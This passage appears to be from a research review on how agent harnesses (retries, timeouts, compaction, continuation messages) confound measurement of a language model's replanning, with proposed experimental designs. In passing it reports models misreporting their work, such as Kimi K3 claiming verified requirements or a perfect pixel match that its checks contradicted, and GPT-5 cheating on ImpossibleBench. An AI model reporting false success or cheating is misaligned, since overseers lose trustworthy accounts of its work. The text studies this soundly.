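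An experimenter can remove a part only if it exists separately. Many harnesses instead use one prompt that asks the model to track the situation, choose an action, reflect on errors and revise its plan. Performance is then $\Phi(\ell(s_t;\pi))$, where a single model call $\ell$ reads the current state $s_t$ under the prompt $\pi$. An experimenter can delete the words "reflect on errors" from $\pi$, but the model produces all its output in one stretch of text, so the deletion may also change how it chooses actions. The model may also keep reflecting without the words. The experiment would measure what the instruction contributes, but it would not isolate reflection. In Jung and Son's harness, by contrast, turning off the reflection code leaves the belief and planning code unchanged.

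Reflexion lies between the two designs. Its reflection is a separate model call, so an experimenter can remove it, as Shinn and colleagues did in the Rust test. But the model that makes the next attempt can still reflect on the last failure if its input includes the record. If removing the call makes no difference, the reflections may have been useless, or the model may have been producing them itself. In the download example, a developer could delete the prompt that asks for a different approach, and a model that reads the timeout might still suggest trying a mirror.

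## Can a harness make a model look worse at replanning than it is?

A model can react only to a failure that appears in its input, but some harnesses let a stuck command hang forever, end the run before the model can respond, or delete the record of the failure. The agent then stops or repeats itself, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the model can't adapt.

### The same hung command in two harnesses

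Li and colleagues found a clear example when they compared six harnesses. One TUA-Bench task asked the agent to move the text in an image to the left. Kimi K3 wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the line that tells GIMP to quit, so the program kept waiting for more input.

Under PI, this was the model's first GIMP command. PI's command tool has no default time limit and the model hadn't set one, so the command never returned. The model received nothing more, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file and a score of zero.

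Under openJiuwen, the model's first two GIMP attempts crashed. It read the errors, moved its script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt was missing the same line and hung, but openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. The model worked out that the script never told GIMP to quit, found that GIMP had already written the image, and checked it pixel by pixel. The run passed after 11 minutes.

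Li and colleagues conclude that the PI run is not evidence that Kimi K3 cannot recover, because the model never received any feedback. They also call the openJiuwen run partly fortunate, since the hung command had already saved its output.

The model is partly responsible for the PI failure, because it wrote the faulty script and could have set a time limit itself. Under PI, GPT-6 Astra set one on 56% to 67% of its commands and got its best scores on two of the three benchmarks. PI therefore suits models that usually set time limits and penalises those that don't, although setting them is a useful skill separate from replanning.

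### Runs that end before the model can respond

About 4% of PI's runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4 (34 runs in total) ended while waiting for a final command that never returned.

OpenHands can also end a run too early when it detects repeated failing actions. This check ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required new content. In one task, the model had worked out a complete design for repairing a payments system, but it sent the same malformed edit four times and OpenHands ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen, so the zero under OpenHands doesn't show that the model failed to find a solution.

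A model's output can also hit a length limit partway through its reasoning. PI ends the run at that point, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs, and 48 of them went on to earn at least partial credit. Its message undoes an interruption caused by the length limit, whereas the "continue" message in the CAPTCHA case overrode the model's own decision to ask a person for help.

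Some interruptions come from outside the agent. On Terminal-Bench 4, connection errors with the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs under PI, and the benchmark counted those runs as failures. Kimi K3 solved 7 of the 63 tasks under PI and 18 under openJiuwen. Someone who saw only the PI score would mistake many connection errors for failures by the model.

Anyone estimating how often a model replans could treat these runs as missing data. Suppose a model meets ten failures. It replans after four, repeats itself after three, and in the other three the run ends before it can respond. Its replanning rate lies between 4 and 7 out of 10. Dropping the three interrupted runs would give 4 out of 7, but that assumes the interruptions are random. They often aren't, since a model that writes careless commands will hang more often.

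### Ending properly and solving the task

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues measure whether a run solved its task separately from whether it ended properly. For each run, let $N = 1$ if it terminated normally and $V = 1$ if it left a result that the grader could evaluate. A run is a valid completion if $U = N \times V = 1$, and the valid completion rate is the average of $U$ over all attempts. A run can be valid even if its answer is wrong. On their set of 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, 25 runs fixed the bug but ended abnormally, so they were not valid completions.

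Kimi K2.7's results on LOCA-Bench show why the distinction matters. Each of the benchmark's 75 tasks requires a long plan using several tools, and the agent passes only if it reaches an exact final state. Kimi K2.7 attempted every task four times in each harness.

| Harness | Runs that solved the task | Valid completion rate | Timeouts or similar failures, of 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 8% | 16% | 235 |
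| OpenCode | 28% | 60% | 120 |
| PI | 34% | 48% | 154 |
| Codex | 54% | 98% | 0 |

The 8% under DeepAgents doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 is poor at long plans, because most of those runs never finished. If every solved task came from a valid run, the model solved about 51% of its valid runs in DeepAgents, compared with about 55% in Codex. It still might not have done equally well in DeepAgents with more time, because the runs that finished were probably on easier tasks.

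DeepAgents isn't solely responsible for the timeouts either, since DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview validly completed 95% of its LOCA-Bench runs there. Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of pairing a particular model and harness with interaction residuals, the part of the pairing's rate that the averages for its model and harness don't predict. Across six benchmarks, DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs to abnormal endings as to missing or unusable results. OpenCode and PI showed the same pattern at lower rates, while Codex lost about as many runs to one as to the other.

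A high valid completion rate can also hide a problem. ClawMark simulates several days of office work and scores partial progress out of 100. Kimi K2.7 validly completed at least 99% of its ClawMark runs in both PI and Codex, but scored about 12 in each. In OpenCode, it validly completed 88% of its runs and scored 70. It used about 56,000 tokens per run in PI and 3.2 million in OpenCode, so it did very little work in PI before its runs ended normally.

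In 40.5% of the PI runs, the model's reasoning described an action it was about to take, but its response contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. No later response followed up on any of these gaps. In a log of actions, the model would appear to have given up. But runs with these gaps scored less than 1.3 points below other runs in the same harness, so the gaps don't explain the low scores. The cause may lie in some other part of the pairing of model and harness.

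### Blocked websites and a five-step limit

In *SCOPE* (December 2025), Pei, Zhen and colleagues report a failure to adapt that seems to come from the model. They analysed over 1.5 million lines of logs from web research agents. In more than 180 cases, the agent used up its retries on a blocked site without trying a different domain or an archived copy. When it met a CAPTCHA or an "Access Denied" page, it often clicked the verify button or refreshed the page.

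A planning agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 and had up to 20 steps, gave jobs to specialist agents. The browser agent also ran on GPT-4.1 but had only five steps, and opening a page, clicking a CAPTCHA button and refreshing would use most of them. Another agent searched the web, so the browser agent could reasonably have reported the block to the planner and let it choose a new source. The count of 180 doesn't show what the planner learned about each block. It also has no denominator, because Pei and colleagues don't report how many blocked sites the agents met or how often they found another source.

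Pei and colleagues tested whether agents needed more steps. Giving the baseline system 50% more steps raised its score on the GAIA benchmark only from 32.73% to 33.13%, and its score on DeepSearch did not change. Agents hit the step limit 250 times instead of 255. This is good evidence that a shortage of steps wasn't the main cause of failure overall. It is weaker evidence about blocked sites, because the test covered all tasks and a 50% increase would give the browser agent only two or three more steps.

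Other evidence suggests that the agents did tend to repeat mistakes. In 70 cases, an agent kept calling a tool by the wrong name even though the error message listed the valid names. The harness also kept the full history, so the agents still had a record of their failures.

Pei and colleagues propose adding a separate model call that reads an error and writes a short rule into the agent's prompt. After a browser agent met a blocked page, one version of this call wrote a rule to hand the job quickly to the search agent, and another wrote a rule to look for other sources, such as Archive.org. These calls used GPT-4.1, the same model as the browser agent. GPT-4.1 could therefore propose another source when the harness asked it to analyse the failure, even though it often didn't when acting as the browser agent.

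The 180 cases support the claim that this system often retried when it should have replanned. They don't show that GPT-4.1 couldn't replan, and they are weak evidence about the flagship models of 2026.

### When the record of a failure disappears

A harness can also cause repetition by removing an earlier failure from the model's input. Many harnesses replace a long history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands among those that mostly rely on some form of summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that information discarded by compaction does not reach the model in later steps.

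Suppose the agent in the download example has learned that the university server is down, but the summary records only that it still needs the dataset. The model will probably try the server again, because nothing in its input shows an earlier attempt. In the log, this looks like a failure to replan.

Let $q$ be the chance that the model chooses the dead server when it doesn't know about the failure, $r$ the chance when it does, and $s$ the chance that the summary keeps the failure. The chance of a repeat after compaction is

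$$s\,r + (1-s)\,q.$$

With $q = 0.9$, $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, the agent repeats the failed attempt half the time, although the model would avoid it nine times out of ten if it knew about the failure.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mostly indirect. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that Codex uses to request a summary. The instruction covers progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and critical data, but doesn't mention failed attempts. A model might still record a dead server as a constraint, and the text that introduces the summary to the next model includes an instruction to avoid duplicating work. The compaction prompt in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) explicitly asks for "actions attempted or blocked".

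*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that compaction keeps information an agent can reread from disk but drops some of the rules it can't reread. A timeout usually leaves no file behind, so a record of one may be just as likely to be dropped, though the finding is about rules. Saving the full history to a file did not consistently improve on ordinary summaries, which suggests that lost details were not limiting scores much on those benchmarks.

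Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced failed runs to their summaries. In one, the summary recorded a wrong amount of money and the agent used it in its final total. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that a model can't detect such errors from the compacted text alone. The harness and the model share responsibility, because the harness controls when to compact and what the prompt requests, but a model, often the same one that runs the agent, writes the summary.

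Compaction was too rare to explain much of the repetition Li and colleagues saw in openJiuwen. With Kimi K3, it happened in only one of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks and one of 120 TUA-Bench tasks. In the Terminal-Bench case, openJiuwen reduced 1,450 messages to three, and the summary still listed the alternatives the model had rejected.

### Repetition that comes from the model

Some failures to adapt come from the model. OpenHands gave five models the same editing tool and the same 282 tasks. Its detector ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs (about 17%) for repeating the malformed edit, and fewer than 1% of the other four models' runs for any repeated action. The harness alone can't explain that difference. Tool design also mattered, since Kimi K3 avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training models to correct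 such calls and changing harnesses to return clearer errors and warn the model before ending a run.

Runs in which the model saw a problem and had time to act are better evidence of poor replanning. Kimi K3 failed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks under openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. In three of those 35, its own checks had found a discrepancy, which it blamed on something outside its work, and the grader failed the agent on that same discrepancy.

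In another task, the agent had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi K3 made real repairs, but then got its measured error down to zero by comparing two different frames. The openJiuwen harness prompted it to check all the requirements again, which gave it another chance to find the mistake. Instead, the model spent seven more turns using the same faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match, though 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. Under DeepSeek Harness, the same model removed the defect and passed, so the failure may not recur in every run.

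## Which experiments separate the model's replanning from the harness's?

Kimi K3 failed the game-console task under openJiuwen and passed it under DeepSeek Harness, but these harnesses differ in tools, prompts and stopping rules, so the two runs can't show which difference mattered. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, points out that when agents differ in both scaffold and model, comparing them cannot show which one causes a difference in behaviour. A better experiment keeps the task fixed, changes one part of the agent at a time, and then changes parts together.

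The download example can serve as the task. Suppose the university server never answers and a mirror holds an identical copy of the file. The experimenter measures the share of runs in which the agent tries another source.

### The bare loop

The experiment starts with the smallest harness that can do the task. The model has a download tool, a web search and a command line, and no tool retries a call automatically. Every command has a time limit, so a command that hangs returns an error, and the model sees every error in full. The run ends when the model stops calling tools. The prompt describes the task without mentioning mirrors or persistence. It also offers a tool for reporting that the task is blocked and describes such a report as an acceptable result.

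In this loop the harness doesn't retry, send continuation messages or call a planner module after a failure, so any switch to another source comes from the model. The model could still have switched by chance, so the experimenter also needs runs in which the server works. If the model goes to a mirror in 10% of those runs, a rate of 12% after timeouts is little evidence of replanning.

Another set of runs varies the error message. "Too many requests, try again in five seconds" calls for a retry, while "this host no longer exists" calls for another source. A model that uses the error message should switch sources far more often after the second one. If it switches equally often after both, it is probably following a habit.

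Even the bare loop influences the model. The exit option sharply cut GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench but might also discourage honest attempts to find another approach, so the experimenter should run the loop without that option too.

### Adding one component at a time

Each further arm, meaning one version of the set-up, adds a single component to the bare loop.

| Component added | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
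|---|---|---|
| Tool repeats each failed call twice | How many retries in the log come from program code | What the model would have done after errors it never saw |
| Persistence instruction | How much the line increases the search for new routes | Whether another wording would have the same effect |
| Continuation message | How often the model finds a new route after deciding to stop | Whether the wording matters or only the extra turn |
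| Reflection step | Whether a request to analyse the failure leads to a new route | Whether the analysis matters or only the extra attempt |
| Planner module with a list of sources | How much switching the program produces | Whether the model would have thought of the same sources |

The continuation arm needs two versions. In one, the harness sends its message only when the model stops without explanation. In the other, it also sends the message when the model has reported a block, which overrides the exit option. In the planner arm, replacing the model with a much weaker one is a useful check. If the agent still moves from the server to the mirror just as often, the list explains the switch.

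*Reasoning Is More Than the Model* presents AlphaDiana, software for experiments of this kind. It holds budgets and logging constant while researchers remove one harness capability at a time. The paper's experiments measure success on reasoning, coding and terminal tasks, but the same approach would work with a blocked download.

### More attempts, or a use of the failure?

Several of these components give the agent extra attempts, and extra attempts alone will sometimes reach the mirror. If a fresh run that knows nothing about the timeout goes straight to a mirror 4% of the time, at least one of twelve such runs will do so about 39% of the time. The baseline for an agent that makes twelve attempts is therefore about 39%.

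Budget-matched resampling provides that comparison. Matching by attempts and matching by tokens give different answers, so a study should report both.

Research on automatically improving harnesses has begun to use the same control. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares rewritten harnesses with simply using more computation per task, under equal budgets. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits a harness's gain into overfitting to the benchmark, extra computation, and a remainder that might carry over to other tasks. In many settings, overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain. A planner module could overfit if its designer wrote the list of sources after seeing the test tasks.

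Resampling also removes the failed commands from the model's input. An agent could use the timeout sensibly and still do no better than fresh runs if anchoring on its failed attempts offset the benefit.

A content-free message, like the notice Verma used as a placebo, keeps that history in place. In the control for a reflection step, the harness sends only "try again" at the same points and allows the same number of further steps. If agents in both arms find the mirror equally often, the request for analysis added nothing beyond the prompt to continue.

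"Try again" implies that stopping was wrong, as openJiuwen's "continue" did when GPT-6 Astra had asked for help with a CAPTCHA. A message such as "Noted" would return the turn to the model with no request. Comparing the model's behavior after each message would measure the effect of the pressure to continue.

### Handing the same failure to different models and harnesses

In ordinary runs, two models rarely encounter the same failure. One may test the server with a small request, while another starts a large download and loses ten minutes. To compare their responses fairly, the experimenter saves the state of a run just after a failure and starts every agent from there.

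Restarting a run from a saved point takes more than the saved conversation, which might mention a half-finished download that doesn't exist on the new machine. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, restores the files, the running processes and the model's context from the same point in a run. Its sandbox also keeps agents from changing outside systems. For the download task, the experimenter should use a simulated server, since a real one might come back online between runs.

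Replaying the recorded actions is the simplest way to rebuild a failure, but it doesn't always work. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests how agents that operate phones recover from errors, using 80 human-checked error states. Replay reproduced 65 of them but not the other 15, partly because some screens list apps by recent use and so depend on earlier tasks. The researchers rebuilt those 15 by hand and saved complete snapshots of the simulated phone.

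*Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers, allowed up to three tries at replay because screen timing sometimes made the replay drift from the original. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checks the replay method by requiring a replay of the full run to reproduce the benchmark's own score. One set of tasks, about airline customer service, failed this check, and the paper reports no result for it.

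Starting two harnesses from the same saved state shows what the harness adds. *AgentRewind* (2026) took 50 runs that had ended after repeated failures and tried two recovery methods from identical copies of the context and environment. Simply continuing recovered 8% of the runs. AgentRewind's own method, which returns both the context and the environment to an earlier point, recovered more. But the researchers chose these runs because continuing had already failed, so 8% is a low estimate of how often continuing works in general.

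The same bias affects comparisons between models. If every saved state comes from a run where model A got stuck, the test favours model B. The experimenter should collect states from both models' runs and start each model from every state.

A history written by model A may also mislead model B, which will read A's plans as its own. Experimenters can test for this by replacing A's comments with a plain list of commands and errors and checking whether the results hold. Moving a history between harnesses creates a similar problem, because the tools have different names and the experimenter must translate the history.

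Starting each model from the same saved state removes differences in how the models reached the failure, but it doesn't measure how often each model would have reached it. A careful model may deserve credit for avoiding the failure.

### Two components at once

Adding components one at a time does not show how they interact. Suppose the experimenter tests the agent with the persistence instruction alone, the continuation message alone, both, and neither. The invented figures below give the share of runs that try a new route in each case.

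| | No continuation message | Continuation message |
|---|---|---|
| **No persistence instruction** | 12% | 34% |
| **Persistence instruction** | 30% | 70% |

The instruction adds 18 points without the message and 36 points with it, for an average effect of 27. The message adds 22 points without the instruction and 40 with it, for an average effect of 31. The interaction is the amount by which the combination exceeds the sum of the separate effects:

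$$70 - 30 - 34 + 12 = 18 \text{ points}.$$

Without an interaction, the agent with both components would have tried a new route in 52% of runs.

Initiator labels help explain the 18 points. The harness sends its message only after the model stops, so until then a run is the same whether or not the harness can send one. About 30% of runs with both the persistence instruction and the harness message should therefore include an unprompted new route. In another 40%, the model finds one only after a message. If the model stopped in every remaining run, the message succeeded in 40 of 70 cases, or 57%. That is more than twice the rate without the persistence instruction, where it succeeded in 22 of 88 cases, or 25%.

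One might still want to know how much of the 70% is due to the model. The answer depends on the accounting:

- Adding each component separately to the bare loop gives the harness 18 + 22 = 40 points and leaves 30 for the model.
- Removing each component from the full harness gives the harness 36 + 40 = 76 points and leaves −6 for the model.
- Using the average effects gives the harness 27 + 31 = 58 points and leaves 12 for the model.

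If the interaction were zero, all three methods would leave 12 points. When the interaction is large, each method assigns the shared 18 points by convention, so there is no single model share.

The first model's 12% rate in the bare loop doesn't carry over to other harnesses, as a comparison with a second model illustrates. Suppose model B tries a new route in 40% of runs in the bare loop and in 45% with both components. B then leads by 28 points in the bare loop but trails by 25 in the full harness, so neither model replans more in general. The first model responds strongly to being told to continue, while B behaves much the same with or without that instruction.

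Experimenters also need to choose the measure of interaction in advance. The instruction multiplies the bare rate by 2.5, and the message multiplies it by about 2.8. If the two effects multiplied together, the agent with both would reach 85%. Its rate is 70%, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more runs will try another route.

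### How many runs it takes

Comparing 12% with 30% requires about 77 runs per cell. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The standard formula for two proportions is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1056+0.2100)}{0.18^2} \approx 77.$$

The four cells then need 308 runs in total. Each average effect uses every run, so its 95% interval is about 10 points either way. The interaction depends on four uncertain rates, and its interval would be about 19 points either way, so an estimate of 18 points would still be compatible with zero. Detecting a true interaction of 18 points with the same 80% chance would take about 182 runs per cell, or 728 in total.

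*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) addressed this difficulty with a larger design, testing four models in five harnesses on rules of conduct for banks, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it could reach the policy only through search (82.1%). But the test for whether harness effects differ between models gave a p-value of 0.07, which the paper calls suggestive. The study is a closer precedent than most because compliance, like replanning, is a behaviour and not just success at a task.

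Repeating one blocked download 77 times shows only how the model handles that download. To draw conclusions about blocked tasks in general, researchers have to spread the runs over many obstacles and account for similarities between runs of the same task.

### What crossed studies have measured

Most studies that cross models with harnesses have measured task scores. *How good is your harness?* uses statistics to estimate how much of the variation in agents' Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores is due to their models and how much to their harnesses. Choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

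Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks in three open-source harnesses. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses. Chance can produce a difference of that size, since *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites ten repeats of one unchanged set-up whose scores varied by up to 6 points. Goose used the fewest tokens per solved task, and OpenCode used about 40 times as many.

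This factor may be too high. Goose's reported total averages out to roughly 700 tokens per turn, which is very little for a program that resends its history at each step, so Goose's counter may omit part of the input. On Harness-Bench (described below), which uses different tasks and models, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode averaged 331,000.

Vats and Golev also found failure patterns that recurred across both models. They conclude that Goose stops cleanly when stuck, OpenHands keeps going and may accept a wrong solution, and OpenCode runs out of time. If so, behavior that seems to come from the model would come from the harness. Across the two models, OpenHands submitted 14 wrong solutions and the others submitted none. The contrast between Goose and OpenCode is weaker. Goose had 35 failures classed as reasoning failures, and OpenCode had 31. OpenCode also had no turn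 limit, so its long runs could not end by reaching one.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger grid in *Harness-Bench*, testing ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. No harness was best for all ten models. For nine of them, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. Each combination of task, model and harness ran only once, so the study could not measure variation between repeats.

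To find unusual pairings, Yao and colleagues compute interaction residuals on these scores. For model $m$ in harness $h$ it is

$$I_{m,h} = \bar{Q}_{m,h} - \bar{Q}_{m,\cdot} - \bar{Q}_{\cdot,h} + \bar{Q}_{\cdot,\cdot},$$

the pairing's score, minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. Their published scores give about −24 points for Qwen in Goose.

The cause has much to do with replanning. Goose offers a command line but no tool for reading text files. In 261 runs that the team inspected, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, nearly always to read a file. Other models had the same tools and used the command line instead, but Qwen was much worse at making that switch. The team learned this by reading the runs, since a residual alone can't show what went wrong.

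In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues apply the same formula to the rate at which runs end properly. Averaged over six benchmarks, Kimi K2.7's rate was 8.7 points above what the separate averages predict when it ran in PI, but only 0.1 above in Codex. The Codex average includes a shortfall of 17.6 points on the SWE-bench tasks and an excess of 14.4 on LOCA-Bench. A study of replanning could miss an interaction in the same way if it averaged over different kinds of obstacles.

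In a two-by-two table, residuals are also smaller than the interaction. In the invented example, the residual of the cell with both components is 4.5 points, a quarter of the 18-point interaction, although both measure the same pattern.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often affects scores more than the model does, for long tasks and models of similar strength. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

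The choice of models and harnesses explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their similar leaderboard scores, but built harnesses ranging from a minimal loop with no retries or recovery to one with structured retries, self-checks and rollback. A grid with similar models and very different harnesses will naturally show a large harness effect. They restrict their claim to comparable models and don't present 7.8 as a universal ratio.

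It also matters whether the interaction between model and harness is assigned to the model or the harness. Their thesis counts it on the harness's side. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which crosses models and harnesses on medical tasks, also includes it in what it calls the harness share. The paper shows that when one averages harness variance over models, and model variance over harnesses, only the two main effects determine which is larger. Both averages contain the same interaction, so one could just as well add it to the model's side.

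Li and colleagues' scores on Terminal-Bench 4 allow a comparison. The table splits the variance in both sets of published scores into a part due to differences between the models' average scores, a part due to differences between the harnesses' average scores, and the interaction between model and harness. Run-to-run noise contributes to all three.

| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
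| *Stop Comparing*: 3 similar models, 3 deliberately different harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues: 5 models, 4 existing harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues: the 3 highest-scoring models only | 48% | 11% | 41% |

The same calculation gives opposite answers in the first two rows. In the third, the interaction is nearly as large as the model's part, because Claude Opus 5 does best in OpenHands while GPT-6 Astra does best in PI. Zhang and colleagues say that a larger model effect among comparable models would falsify their thesis. The third row would do so if these three models count as comparable, but the thesis has no independent test for that.

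Other evidence suggests that the model matters more than the harness. Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Rodionov reports that, among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation than the agent design did, although the design still mattered for any given model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated effects across many benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Its statistical model has no interaction term, so it can't show whether particular pairings of model and harness did unusually well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, concludes that public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 don't support crediting the harness alone.

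Studies are unlikely to arrive at a universal ratio of model to harness effects, since each chooses its own models and harnesses. The scores in dispute also don't isolate replanning, because an agent can score well without ever changing its route after a failure if its model seldom makes mistakes or its harness allows more time. *Stop Comparing* proposes a closer measure, the chance that an agent returns to useful work within a set number of steps after an error, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their grid. Even that measure would combine the model's recoveries with the harness's unless someone recorded whether the model or the harness initiated each step.

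### What a study should disclose

Undisclosed time limits can mislead readers. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving the same OpenAI model from Codex to another harness, Terminus 2, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but allowing more time per task closed the gap. A reader who didn't know the time limits might have concluded that Terminus 2 prevented the model from solving the tasks, when the model mainly needed more time.

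Zhang and colleagues suggest that every published agent score come with a "harness card" covering execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. They also recommend at least two models crossed with two harnesses, with the task order, environment, evaluation script, model settings and stopping rules held constant. A study of replanning may need to vary a stopping rule on purpose, in which case the rule becomes one of the factors. Such a study should also publish:

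- the complete input the model received in each arm;
- the retry settings at every layer, and the text and trigger of each continuation message;
- the time, token and turn limits, and what the harness does when the model reports that it is blocked;
- the versions of the model and harness, and the reasoning effort;
- the number of runs, errors shown to the model, attempts and new routes in each arm, with the initiator of each new route;
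- the saved failure states, the model whose run produced each one, and the results of the replay check.

Before the first run, the experiment plan should define what counts as a new route. A different web address on the same dead server could count as a new route or as a retry, and an experimenter who decides after seeing the logs could change every result in the table.

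## Does the distinction hold for models trained inside a harness, and when does it matter?

A crossed experiment treats the model and the harness as parts that the experimenter can swap freely. But developers now often train a model by running it inside a harness and reinforcing whatever worked, so the harness can shape the model's behavior before anyone tests it. Let $r(\theta, h)$ be the rate at which a model with trained weights $\theta$ keeps going after a failure in harness $h$. If the weights came from training in harness $h_0$, the rate becomes $r(\theta(h_0), h)$, which depends on both harnesses.

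A step the model takes unprompted still counts as model-initiated, even if the model learned to take it while training inside a harness. But deleting the harness's retry code may not remove all of that code's effects, because the model may have learned to retry on its own.

### How a retry can move from the program into the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each run, and training makes the outputs in the better runs more likely. A widely used version called GRPO compares each run with the average of a group of runs on the same task. In simplified form, it changes the weights by

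$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i \big(R_i - \bar R\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's average, and $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives output $a_{i,t}$ after input $s_{i,t}$.

Suppose the server in the download example times out once and then recovers. In a group of eight runs, three retry and get the file, for a reward of 1, while five report the failure and stop, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.375, so each successful run has a weight of +0.625 in the sum and each of the others has a weight of −0.375. The update makes the model more likely to retry after a timeout and less likely to stop. After many such tasks, the model may retry in a harness that has no retry code and no instruction to continue.

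GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. If a model repeats a failing call six times, then searches for a mirror and succeeds, training reinforces the six useless repeats as strongly as the search. A related method, GiGPO, adds separate credit for individual steps.

Training inside a harness can be limited to the text the model wrote. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains a model through an unmodified harness. A relay between the model and the harness records every model call, and the software trains the model only on the model's own output. The harness's messages remain in the input, but the model is not trained to write them.

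If the model proposes one download and the tool silently makes three attempts, training reinforces the single proposal, and the model gets no practice at reading a timeout. Continuation messages can also make the model less persistent. In a bare loop, a model that stops too early gets no reward, but if a harness replies "continue", the run can still succeed. The model may then learn to continue only when told to. A harness that retries often during training could therefore produce a less persistent model than a bare loop would. This prediction follows from how the method assigns credit, and nobody appears to have tested it.

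Training by imitation carries a different risk. If a log attributes a program's silent retries to the model, a model trained to copy the log will learn to issue them itself.

### What happens when the harness changes

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on software tasks through four harnesses. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points with Codex, 6.2 with Pi, 4.8 with Claude Code and 0.6 with Qwen Code. The harness clearly affects how much a model gains from training. The gains also depend on how well the model worked in each harness before training, and Qwen's developers may have already prepared it for Qwen Code. A higher score could come from better tool use, fewer hung commands or more persistence, so the scores don't show which habits the model learned. They also don't show whether the version trained through Codex would do better in Pi.

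Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the harness changes after training. They used ALFWorld, the household tasks from the Reflexion experiments, with 3,553 tasks for training and 274 for testing. Their harness consists only of the tool descriptions and the hints that accompany each observation, with no retry code. The simplest version gives each tool a one-line description. The middle version also lists, after every step, the tools that would work in the current state. The most detailed version adds fuller descriptions and tells the agent what it is carrying.

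They then changed the tools without changing what the tools could do. In the milder change, "Go" became "NavigateTo". In the stronger one, 13 tools became five, with moving, opening and closing as options of a single tool. The prompt described the new tools, and a call in the old format returned "Invalid tool format".

Agents trained with the plainest harness could match the others while the tools stayed the same, but their success rate fell drastically after the stronger change to the tools. Agents trained with richer information adapted better. Adding the rich harness only after training recovered little of the benefit. Kim and colleagues report that, without an informative harness, training had no effect on the smaller model.

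These results show that what a model learns can depend on the harness it learned in, even when its instructions are up to date. They are weaker evidence about replanning. An agent that saw "Invalid tool format" had a clear reason to change its call, but a success rate doesn't show whether it kept sending the old one. The simulator also supplied the list of usable tools, and few real tasks could provide such a list. If an agent switched to a tool on that list after a failure, its new approach would come partly from the harness.

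Varying the harness during training might reduce the dependence. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) describes training on runs from four harnesses and checking whether the gains persist in one the model has not seen. It also notes that Kimi K3's developers varied harness configurations in training. Yet Kimi K3 was the model that kept sending OpenHands a malformed edit, so varied training did not prevent every mismatch. *Harness-S* (2026) uses specialised harnesses to rescue runs that fail in an ordinary one. It aims to transfer skill from harness to model by training a single model on those successes so that it still works in the ordinary harness.

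### A test for a learned retry habit

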